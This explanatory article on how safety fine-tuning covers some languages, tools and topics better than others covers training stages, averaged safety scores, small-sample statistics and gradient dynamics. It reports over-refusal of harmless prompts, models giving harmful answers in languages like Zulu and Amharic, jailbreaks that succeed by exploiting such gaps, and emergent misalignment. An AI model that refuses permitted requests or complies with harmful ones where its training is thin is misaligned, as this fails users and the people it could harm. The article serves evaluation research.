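# Uneven Coverage of Safety Fine-Tuning Across a Model's Behaviours and Inputs

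## What safety fine-tuning does and what it means to cover an input

Developers first pretrain a large language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Safety fine-tuning is later training, on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, that developers use to stop harmful behaviour. It is part of post-training, which includes all training after pretraining and also teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and use tools.

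Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. The proportions are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published all of the training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in all of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Safety training accounts for only a fraction of the post-training tokens.

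### The training stages

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts, write the responses they want (or have another model write them), and train the model to give each token of those responses a higher probability. For safety, the prompts are harmful requests and the responses are refusals. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal (declining harmless requests). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of 2.15 million prompts for the chat version of the model. About 110,000, or 5%, come from the three datasets listed under safety. Another 100,000 are multilingual and 228,000 concern tool use, and the paper lists both groups outside the safety category. A mixture can therefore include refusals and examples in a particular language without including any refusals in that language.

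Learning from preferences asks only which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook account by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual quantity to maximise as

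average over training prompts of [reward] − β × [KL divergence from the starting model]

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. The average runs over the prompts in the training set. A prompt in a language that nobody included adds neither reward nor penalty to the total, so whatever happens to the model's behaviour there is a side effect of training on something else.

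Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, again with the starting model as the reference. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on supervised examples and then with DPO, and tested it on prompts in dozens of languages other than English. The supervised stage cut harmful answers from 15.9% to 1.7% of attack prompts but raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO then reduced those refusals to 5.3%, while harmful answers rose slightly to 2.0%.

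Reinforcement learning environments extend the method to longer tasks. An environment consists of a starting prompt, a grader that scores what the model did, and sometimes tools that the model can call. The grader can be a program that checks the answer for mathematics or code, but for safety it is more often another model applying written criteria. Standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, treats one prompt and one response as the whole episode, while an environment with tools can run for many steps, with each result feeding into the next input. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that adding a small fraction of data that rewards beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run improved behaviour beyond what that data covered. By contrast, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of the environments meant to teach Anthropic's Claude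 4 harmlessness were chats without tools, and that the training generalised poorly to work with tools.

### Regions, behaviours and failure rates

A claim that a model is safe is always about some behaviour on some set of inputs. A behaviour is anything in the output that a test can recognise, such as refusing, giving instructions for a crime, or calling a tool that deletes a user's files. A region is a set of inputs grouped by a stated feature, such as language, topic, format or the presence of tools. The failure rate in a region is the share of its test cases in which the model does the harmful thing that safety fine-tuning aimed to stop. If a model gives usable help on 12 of 200 harmful Swahili requests, its failure rate there is 6%. Neuwinger and colleagues call this the attack success rate and report over-refusal alongside it, because a model that refuses everything has a failure rate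 of zero.

Nothing inside the model determines where one region ends and the next begins. Neuwinger and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models in 59 languages besides English, 16 of which they had kept out of the training data. When those 16 languages are treated as one region, the failure rate of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, was 2.3% after training. In Zulu, one of the 16, the rate was 9.7%, not much below the 12.4% measured before training.

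Grouping prompts by culture reveals still other failures. The same team took harmful requests with blank slots and filled them either with generic terms in the target language or with local groups, events or institutions, keeping the surrounding wording fixed. The two versions produced harmful answers about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that appeared under either version appeared under both. A developer who sorts prompts by language alone would see two similar averages and miss this difference.

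Dividing the inputs into smaller regions requires more testing, and the failure rate measured in each region is noisier. If a region's true failure rate is 2%, fifty test prompts will produce no failures more than a third of the time. Any division is a compromise between detail and certainty, and two developers who divide the inputs differently can report different coverage for the same model.

### Data coverage, effect coverage and test coverage

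Coverage has three senses that are easy to confuse. Data coverage is the range of regions that the fine-tuning examples include. Effect coverage is the range of regions where fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. Test coverage is the range of regions that the safety tests include.

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) reports that fine-tuning changed how often a model refused harmful requests in Swahili, a language absent from the training data. The experiment started with Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that already refused many harmful requests, and trained it further on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. A second version of the training also used 47 of the model's own refusals, in the same three languages, to correct any update that would have weakened refusing. The model initially refused 50.9% of harmful Swahili requests. That share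 fell by 9.3 percentage points after the plain training and rose by 4.6 points after the training with refusals. Since the harmless data were identical, the gap of nearly 14 points comes from how the second version used refusals written in other languages.

Swahili therefore had some effect coverage despite having no data coverage. Nikkumbh and colleagues found this by testing in Swahili. They observe that teams adapting such a model often repeat the safety check only in English or in the languages they trained on. A company that did so here would have had no test coverage of Swahili either, and would have missed both the loss in the first version and the gain in the second.

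The exact figures deserve some caution. The automatic classifier that scored the answers agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 80% of the time in English, Korean and Chinese, but less often in Swahili, where the labels relied on a translation back into English. Swahili refusals changed in both versions, but the share of Swahili answers that the classifier flagged as harmful showed no detectable change in either. Effect coverage is always specific to a behaviour, since a model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers.

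Safety training data can also cover a type of input without making the model safer on it. Neuwinger and colleagues included Amharic among their training languages, but Olmo-3-7B's failure rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training. One possible explanation is that the model at first wrote Amharic too badly to help anyone, and training improved its Amharic more than its refusals. Although safety training carried over into Swahili, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it does not reliably transfer from English to other languages.

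Test coverage can be narrow at leading laboratories too. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that violated the company's usage policy. For that abridged evaluation, Anthropic ran the single-turn tests (one request and one response) only in English, so the figure doesn't show whether the model does as well in other languages, such as Swahili.

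### KL divergence

Effect coverage depends on how much fine-tuning changed a model on a given input. This change is commonly measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the penalty used in RLHF. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, then averaging these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights.

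Suppose that a model can only refuse or comply. Before fine-tuning it refuses a certain English request 20% of the time, and afterwards 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new model from the old is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.35 − 0.21 = 1.15

Now put the same request in a language that the training hardly touched, and let refusals there go from 20% to only 30%:

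0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03

By this measure, fine-tuning changed the model about forty times as much in English as in the other language. The same principle applies to a real response, which is a long string of tokens with thousands of candidates at every step.

The divergence depends on the order of comparison. Comparing the new English behaviour with the old gives 1.15, while comparing the old with the new gives 1.36. The divergence also does not show whether refusals increased or decreased. A model that goes from refusing half of the time to refusing 90% of the time has the same divergence from its starting point, 0.37, as one that goes from half to 10%. A large value shows that training changed the model's behaviour on an input, but someone still has to check whether the model became safer there. A small value can be harmless if the model already behaved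 well before training.

### Mismatched generalization

The idea that safety training might generalize less broadly than capabilities goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Wei et al. proposed two reasons why people could still get harmful answers from safety-trained models. The first is competing objectives, where a model's training to be useful and its training to be safe can conflict on the same prompt. The second is mismatched generalization, which occurs when "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist".

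Wei and colleagues argue that the second cause arises because pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. A model therefore acquires many abilities that the safety examples never touch. When a harmful request calls on one of those abilities, the model may be able to understand it and carry it out without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues designed prompts to exploit the two causes and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest safety-trained models of the time. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested. This is good evidence that such gaps existed in 2023, though an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't intend.

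They also expected that making models bigger would not help and might make matters worse, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. The Olmo 3 figures show how large the imbalance can be, but its size alone does not determine whether safety training leaves gaps. A ratio of 130 to 1 would be hopeless if every region needed its own examples, but the evidence from languages shows that some regions don't. In experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B ended with a failure rate of 2.1% across the 16 languages missing from its safety data and 2.0% across those included. Mismatched generalization explains why gaps are likely somewhere, but it is not enough to predict where, and Zulu and Amharic were not obvious candidates in advance.

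Developers cannot avoid this problem by writing an example for every case, because, as Kutasov and colleagues say, nobody can list every scenario in which Claude might misbehave. They suspect that where safety training is too thin, a model reverts to behaviour it learned in pretraining. How serious the problem is depends on whether such gaps exist in models trained by current methods, whether developers can measure them before users run into them, and whether further training can repair them.

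## How an average safety score can hide a weak region

Developers and outside testers usually sum up a safety test in an aggregate score, one number that averages the failure rates of many regions. If region r makes up a share w_r of the test prompts and has a failure rate f_r, then

aggregate score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k

where the weights add up to 1. Counting all the failures and dividing by the number of prompts gives the same result, so a tester who pools everything has chosen weights without writing any down. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain that its top-level grade comes from the percentage of unsafe responses across all 12 hazard categories. The grade is meant to help non-specialists decide questions such as whether to release or buy a system, and each hazard also has a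 grade of its own.

The table below applies the formula to an invented model.

| Region | Share of tests | Failure rate | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 70% | 1% | 0.70 |
| English tool use | 15% | 6% | 0.90 |
| Other widely spoken languages | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Rarely written languages | 3% | 30% | 0.90 |
| All regions | 100% | | 2.86% |

The weighted average is 2.86%. The plain average, which counts every region equally, is 10%, and the worst-region rate is 30%.

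Now suppose the developer retrains the model, and failures in English chat fall to 0% while failures in the rarely written languages rise to 50%. The weighted average improves to 2.76%, but the plain average rises to 14.75% and the worst-region rate to 50%. The change in English chat lowers the weighted average by 0.70 points, and the change in the rarely written languages raises it by only 0.60. At these weights, a one-point drop in the English chat failure rate outweighs a rise of up to 23 points in the rarely written languages. A team that picks models by the weighted average alone would pick the retrained one.

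The other two scores also have weaknesses. The plain average depends on where testers draw the boundaries between regions. If they split the rarely written languages into three regions, each with a 30% failure rate, the average rises from 10% to 16.7% with no change in the model. The worst-region rate depends only on the region with the highest failure rate, so failures in tool use could climb from 6% to 29% without affecting it. Indices of inequality such as the Gini coefficient measure how unevenly failures are spread across regions.

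### Test weights and real use

The weights in the table are shares of test prompts, and harmful requests in real use may be distributed quite differently. If 40% of harmful requests came through English chat, 30% through tool use, 20% in other widely spoken languages and 10% in rarely written ones, the original model would fail on 5.8% of them and the retrained model on 7.4%, even though the retrained model did slightly better on the test prompts.

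Benchmark designers often choose prompts for their difficulty, which also affects how much each kind of prompt counts toward the average score. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in English and Chinese, 31% of which wrap a harmful request in an elaborate but innocent-looking task. Across 11 open models, failure rates on the wrapped prompts were 1.9 to 8.4 times as high as on the rest. An overall score would depend heavily on the share of wrapped prompts, which reflects how the team built the dataset, not how often real users disguise their requests.

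Comparisons are even less reliable when two models face different mixes of tests. Suppose an old model fails 1% of the time in chat and 6% in tool use, and a new one fails 0.8% and 5%. The new model is better at both, but if testers gave the old model 90% chat prompts and the new model equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate would be 1.5% for the old model and 2.9% for the new one. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that it involves no logical contradiction, only groups of unequal size. Using the same weights for both models prevents the reversal, because a model with lower rates in every region then always has the lower total. It does not help with the four-region example, where one region improved and another got worse.

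When the mixes do differ, statisticians recompute the rates with common weights. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) did this in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* to compare how often models refuse prompts about different groups of people. Some groups appear more often in hateful test prompts, which models refuse more often anyway. The researchers therefore calculated each group's refusal rate separately for hateful and harmless prompts, then averaged the two with the same weights for every group. This changed refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken-7B.

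An aggregate score can also show no change when some regions have clearly changed. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model against one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The aggregate results showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts the models became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper likens this to Simpson's paradox, but an aggregate can hide losses without reversing a trend, because gains elsewhere can cancel them out.

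### How far scores spread across domains

Tests of real models show gaps as large as the invented ones. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on ten domains with 25 prompts each, then removed 24 of the 250 prompts because the automatic grader had scored them inconsistently. On average, 73.2% of responses were safe, but the domain averages ranged from 95.7% for misinformation down to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%, but only 45.5% of its responses on privacy and impersonation were safe. Cohere's Command R had the worst overall score, 52.4%, but reached 90.9% on misinformation. The overall scores hid these differences even though they weight all ten domains equally.

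Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what is unsafe. The test counts impersonating a real person without consent as a violation, but Contreras notes that developers may see imitations of public figures as creative or satirical. So a model can score badly in a domain because its developer never meant to forbid the behaviour.

Newer models have similar gaps. Li and colleagues picked out three with nearly equal overall failure rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear topics ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Category averages also hid differences. The three models' failure rates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on its animal welfare subcategory. Li and colleagues chose these examples for their large gaps from 34 mid-level categories, which averaged about 100 prompts each, so chance probably explains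 some of the difference.

Publishing a grade for every domain helps only if readers know what each system is compared with. Except for its top grade, AILuminate grades a system relative to a reference score, which comes from the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference failure rate in one hazard category is 20%, a system that also fails on 20% of prompts there earns a "Good". A region where every model is weak can therefore look acceptable.

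### Weak regions that nobody has labelled

Testers can only break a score down by regions they know about. Medical imaging researchers encountered this problem years before language models were widely used. They call it hidden stratification, where a category contains distinct subsets nobody has labelled and a model does badly on some of them.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray showing the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed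 lung. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain but only 0.77 on untreated cases, which can be fatal. The overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

Looking through errors in this way can reveal subsets that nobody expected, but a reviewer may overlook rare ones. Another method is to write a fuller list of subsets in advance and label the test data accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this and found that a model which caught 98.1% of hip fractures caught only 90.0% of subtle ones. However, such a list contains only the subsets its writer thought of. The researchers also tried an algorithm that groups images by the model's internal features and compares error rates between groups. It worked for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error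 group. It did not separate X-rays of bones and joints into useful groups.

Language models have the same problem. A single score for a "hate" category, for instance, can hide differences between the groups under attack. The detailed topic list that Li and colleagues used is a way to name subsets in advance. But a subset with a high error rate isn't always important. One model for bone and joint X-rays scored 0.91 overall but only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the gap was unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. A safety team likewise has to consider how much harm each failure does, as well as how often failures occur.

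In medicine, the response has been to test subsets separately. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls these tests an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and notes that they need data identifying each subset. That data is often missing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about their images, and that training methods designed to protect the worst-performing group typically assume somebody has already identified the groups.

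### Refusal rates combine different failures

Different behaviours can also produce the same average. Suppose that half of the prompts in a test are harmful. A model that refuses only the harmful prompts has a refusal rate of 50%, and so does a model that refuses a random half of the prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured the two kinds of failure separately in 21 open models. The table shows results for four of these models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus some prompts that are actually harmful.

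| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a model developed for India, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one rate provides essentially no information about the other. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a sample this small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Still, cases like Airavata show that a high refusal rate does not make a model safe.

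### Results that change from run to run

Many safety benchmarks send each prompt once, although language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The share of prompts that received different labels in different runs ranged from 18% to 28% across the models and averaged 24.9%. The average fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

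For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label among the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. A single response agreed with the most common of five labels for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, and for 90.3% at temperature 1. Many of these disagreements cancel out in an average over 876 prompts, but in a region of 20 or 30 they can change the result a lot. They also cluster in certain regions. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable by Larsen's definition, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

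The average safety score can improve while behaviour becomes less predictable. Full compliance with harmful requests was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, where labels changed most often. Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature may just have been less coherent. Users can also repeat a prompt. Among prompts that produced full help at least once, the median expected number of attempts to get it was two.

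Training also adds randomness. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled varied from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. A developer who compares two training methods with one run each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the method.

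The choice of judge can determine which region appears weakest. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automatic safety judges on models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. The judges flagged similar shares of responses overall (14%, 17% and 20%) but differed widely by topic. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on unsafe answers (0.356). Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate, and they warn that the error band around a result can span several grades.

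Some responses marked unsafe aren't safety failures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, after training on multiple-choice questions, answered many harmful requests with a single letter. The judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Before trying to repair a weak region, developers should read a sample of its responses.

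### Chance variation in small regions

Breaking an average down can also create weak regions that do not exist. Take a model with a true failure rate of 5% everywhere, and test it on 50 regions with 40 prompts each. The expected number of failures per region is two. The probability that a particular region has six or more, an observed rate of at least 15%, is about 1.4%. With 50 regions, the probability that at least one of them does is

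1 − (1 − 0.0139)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

so there is an even chance of finding a "weak region" three times as bad as the average. About six other regions would have no failures. A developer who spent a month repairing the worst region and then tested it again would probably see an improvement even if the repair had done nothing.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Six failures in 40 prompts is a rate of 15%, and the Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives an interval of 7% to 29%. Sixty failures in 400 prompts is also 15%, but the interval narrows to between 12% and 19%.

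In the example of 50 regions, the interval of 7% to 29% misses the true rate of 5% because somebody picked out the worst region after seeing the results. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among all 50 regions. The interval then widens to 4% to 41%, which includes the true rate. The gap in the four-region table is harder to attribute to chance. If the table came from 1,000 prompts, the rarely written languages would have only 30 prompts and nine failures, but even the lower end of their 95% interval, 17% to 48%, would be far above the 1% in English chat.

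Published tests are often too small for this kind of comparison. The 45.5% for Claude Haiku 3.5 comes from 22 prompts, which gives an interval of 27% to 65%. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models in that test after correcting for multiple comparisons, even though the best and worst were 34 points apart overall. The statistical test used each model's ten domain scores, so the large differences between domains counted as noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing models on the same items, which removes the noise they share. Its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used in their experiments, has only ten prompts in each of its 44 categories.

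The number of prompts can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because 40 rewordings of one request contain less information than 40 separate requests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) therefore clusters prompts by meaning and assumes one success rate per cluster. Testers also have to decide whether the interval describes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of such questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates the two, and NIST's summary of the report notes that evaluators may not make clear which one they mean. For safety, the wider population is usually the relevant one, since users will not limit themselves to the prompts in the test.

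Partial pooling gives better estimates for small regions by combining each region's own result with the overall average:

estimate = [n / (n + m)] × region's observed rate + [m / (n + m)] × overall rate

Here n is the number of prompts in the region, and m is the number of prompts the overall average counts for. The statistical model estimates m from the data. When regions differ no more than chance would predict, m is large and every estimate stays close to the average, but m shrinks if they differ a lot. With m = 60, a region that failed on six of 40 prompts in a test with an overall rate of 5% gets an estimate of 9%. If it had failed on 60 of 400, the estimate would be 13.7%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes partial pooling as a compromise between treating all groups as one and treating each separately, and finds it particularly useful when sample sizes are uneven. The mixed models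 that Keller and colleagues compare with simple averaging use the same principle.

Partial pooling can also understate a real problem. The rarely written languages in the four-region table had nine failures in 30 prompts, and the same m would lower their estimate from 30% to about 12%. A good statistical model would use a smaller m for regions this different, but four regions provide little information for setting it. It is safer to report the observed rate and its interval next to the pooled estimate, and to run more tests in that region. A few hundred new prompts, written before anyone has seen the results, would show whether the rate is closer to 12% or 30%.

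### When one average is enough

A single average is often enough to rank models. *CompanionBench* (2026) tested 28 systems as emotional companions and compared the overall ranking with the rankings in 24 subgroups of users and situations, in two languages. The rank correlations ranged from 0.823 to 0.996, with a median of 0.952, where 1 means the same order. Some subgroups were harder than others, but mostly for all systems. Evidence also suggests that models differ in safety mostly along one dimension. However, *CompanionBench* left acute crises out of its release, so its rankings do not cover the situation where a bad answer could do the most damage.

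A model can rank well overall and still be unsafe in some regions. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored 13 models on several kinds of risk that unfold over a conversation. The median gap between a model's overall average and its average on its two weakest kinds was 0.73 scale points. Some gap is inevitable because the weakest kinds are picked after the scores are known, but GLM-4-9B's gap was about twice the median, with an average of 0.61 overall and −0.85 on its two weakest kinds.

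A weighted average is also the right number for estimating total harm if the weights match real use and failures are about equally serious. If a million harmful requests were divided as in the four-region table, the original model would produce about 28,600 harmful answers, 9,000 of them in rarely written languages. But the relevant figure for deciding whether to release the model to speakers of those languages is the 30% failure rate in those languages. An average can replace the regional rates only if they are similar, and testers need enough prompts in each region to check that they are.

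## Why training signal reaches some inputs and not others

Training signal is the effect that training examples have on a model's behaviour on a particular input. Some of it comes directly from examples of the same kind of input, and depends on how many there are and how much the model still has to learn from them. The rest comes indirectly from training on other kinds of input, and depends on how similarly the model processes those inputs and this one.

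### The direct push on a region

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. For one example the loss is −ln p, where p is that probability, and the total loss is the average over all examples. To reduce it, training computes the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss rises with each of the model's parameters, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so grouping the examples by region gives

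overall gradient = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_k g_k

where s_r is region r's share of the examples and g_r is their average gradient. A region with no examples adds nothing to the sum, however often the model fails there.

The gradients shrink as the model learns. If the desired response is a single token, the gradient on the model's score for that token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Ren (2025) calls this the prediction gap in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The gap is 0.8 when p is 20% and 0.01 when p is 99%. In longer responses, the gradient also weakens at later positions, according to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026).

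Suppose that 95% of the refusal examples are in English and 5% are in Swahili, and that the gap starts at 0.8 in both. The English push is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the Swahili push is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Once the model has learned the English examples and their gap has fallen to 0.02, the English push is 0.019. If the Swahili gap is still 0.8, the Swahili push is now larger than the English one. A small share therefore delays learning but does not prevent it, as long as training continues. Fine-tuning often makes only one or a few passes over the data, so it may end before the model learns the less common examples.

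In reinforcement learning, a region of inputs can have plenty of prompts and still receive almost no signal, because training can reward a behaviour only when the model produces it. Suppose refusing a harmful request earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0, and let p be the probability of refusing. The expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to the model's logit for refusing is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the model refuses half of the time but only 0.0099 when it refuses 1% of the time, even though it has more to learn in the second case. At 1%, a supervised example with a written refusal would give a gradient of 0.99, which is 100 times as large.

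Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient on an input approaches zero as the reward becomes the same for all of the model's likely responses, even if that reward is poor. The optimiser Adam doesn't solve this problem, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch without correcting the imbalance between the inputs in it. In tests with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven text-generation datasets had many such inputs, and reinforcement learning raised the reward on them only slightly. A short stage of supervised training beforehand helped a lot. On some datasets, using 1% of the inputs for that stage was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached when the stage used all of them.

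These models are far weaker than current ones, but the proof applies to any model that turns scores into probabilities in the standard way. A newer model may refuse often enough in most regions to learn from its own responses, but the problem remains wherever it complies nearly every time.

### How an update spreads to other inputs

Since all regions share the same parameters, a step that lowers the loss on one input usually changes the loss on others. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on input x, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training on x changes the parameters by −η g(x). For a small change in the parameters, the loss on another input x′ changes by approximately g(x′) times that change, which gives

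change in loss on x′ ≈ −η × [g(x′) · g(x)]

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. If it is positive, training on x also lowers the loss on x′. If it is zero, the loss on x′ doesn't change, and if it is negative, the loss on x′ rises. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses the term "learning dynamics" for how learning one example influences predictions on others.

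A model with three parameters can show the effect. It multiplies each of a request's three features by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. The probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The starting weights give each of the three requests in the table a 20% chance of refusal, and training then uses only the English request. A step with a learning rate of 1 raises each request's score by the current English gap times the inner product of that request's features and the English request's features.

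| Request | Features | Inner product with English | Refusals after one step | Refusals once English reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 55% | 99% |
| French chat | (1, 0.8, 0) | 1.8 | 51% | 98% |
| Tool use | (0.1, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 21% | 25% |

French ends up almost as safe as English without any French training examples. Tool use barely improves, though a developer who watched only the training loss would think training was complete. More training on the English request would not help much, because by then the English gap is only 0.01.

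With a full training set, the push on an input is the average of such inner products over all the examples. A large region that is only slightly similar to the input can therefore matter more than a small region that is very similar. If 95% of the examples each have 5% of the effect of an example from the input's own region, together they contribute 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. That is more than the 0.02 the input's own region contributes if it has 2% of the examples. This may be how refusals in English, Korean and Chinese raised refusals in Swahili in the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues.

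The same process also spreads refusals to harmless inputs. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, rose above 20%. Gradient similarity between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, estimated using 25 prompts of each type, was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate the two.

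Lu and colleagues then tested whether the similarity was the cause. Before safety training, they added a stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. Afterwards, the model refused fewer harmless prompts and kept most of its safety. XSTest, one of the five over-refusal benchmarks, also supplied the look-alikes for the extra stage, so results on the other four are better evidence. The similarity estimates cover only the first token of each response, although that token often determines whether the model refuses.

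Gradient similarity predicts the spread of harmful behaviour less reliably. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the gradients of individual training examples with those of the harmful responses the model gave later. Classifying the training examples by this similarity alone gave an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

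The results may be mixed partly because the formula describes a single small step, whereas fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps and the gradients change along the way. Adam also scales the step separately for each parameter, so the plain inner product is not quite the right measure of similarity. Ren notes that the theory behind this approach, which treats a network as nearly linear around its current parameters, does not fully capture how the internal features of real networks change during training.

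Fine-tuning can also erode safety faster than a smooth average would suggest. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews cases where fine-tuning on harmless instructions sharply reduced refusals of adversarial prompts within five steps. It concludes that the damage depends on the task in ways that similarity does not explain. Gradient similarity can therefore help explain why behaviour changed on nearby inputs, but a developer can't rely on it to certify that behaviour on distant inputs stayed the same.

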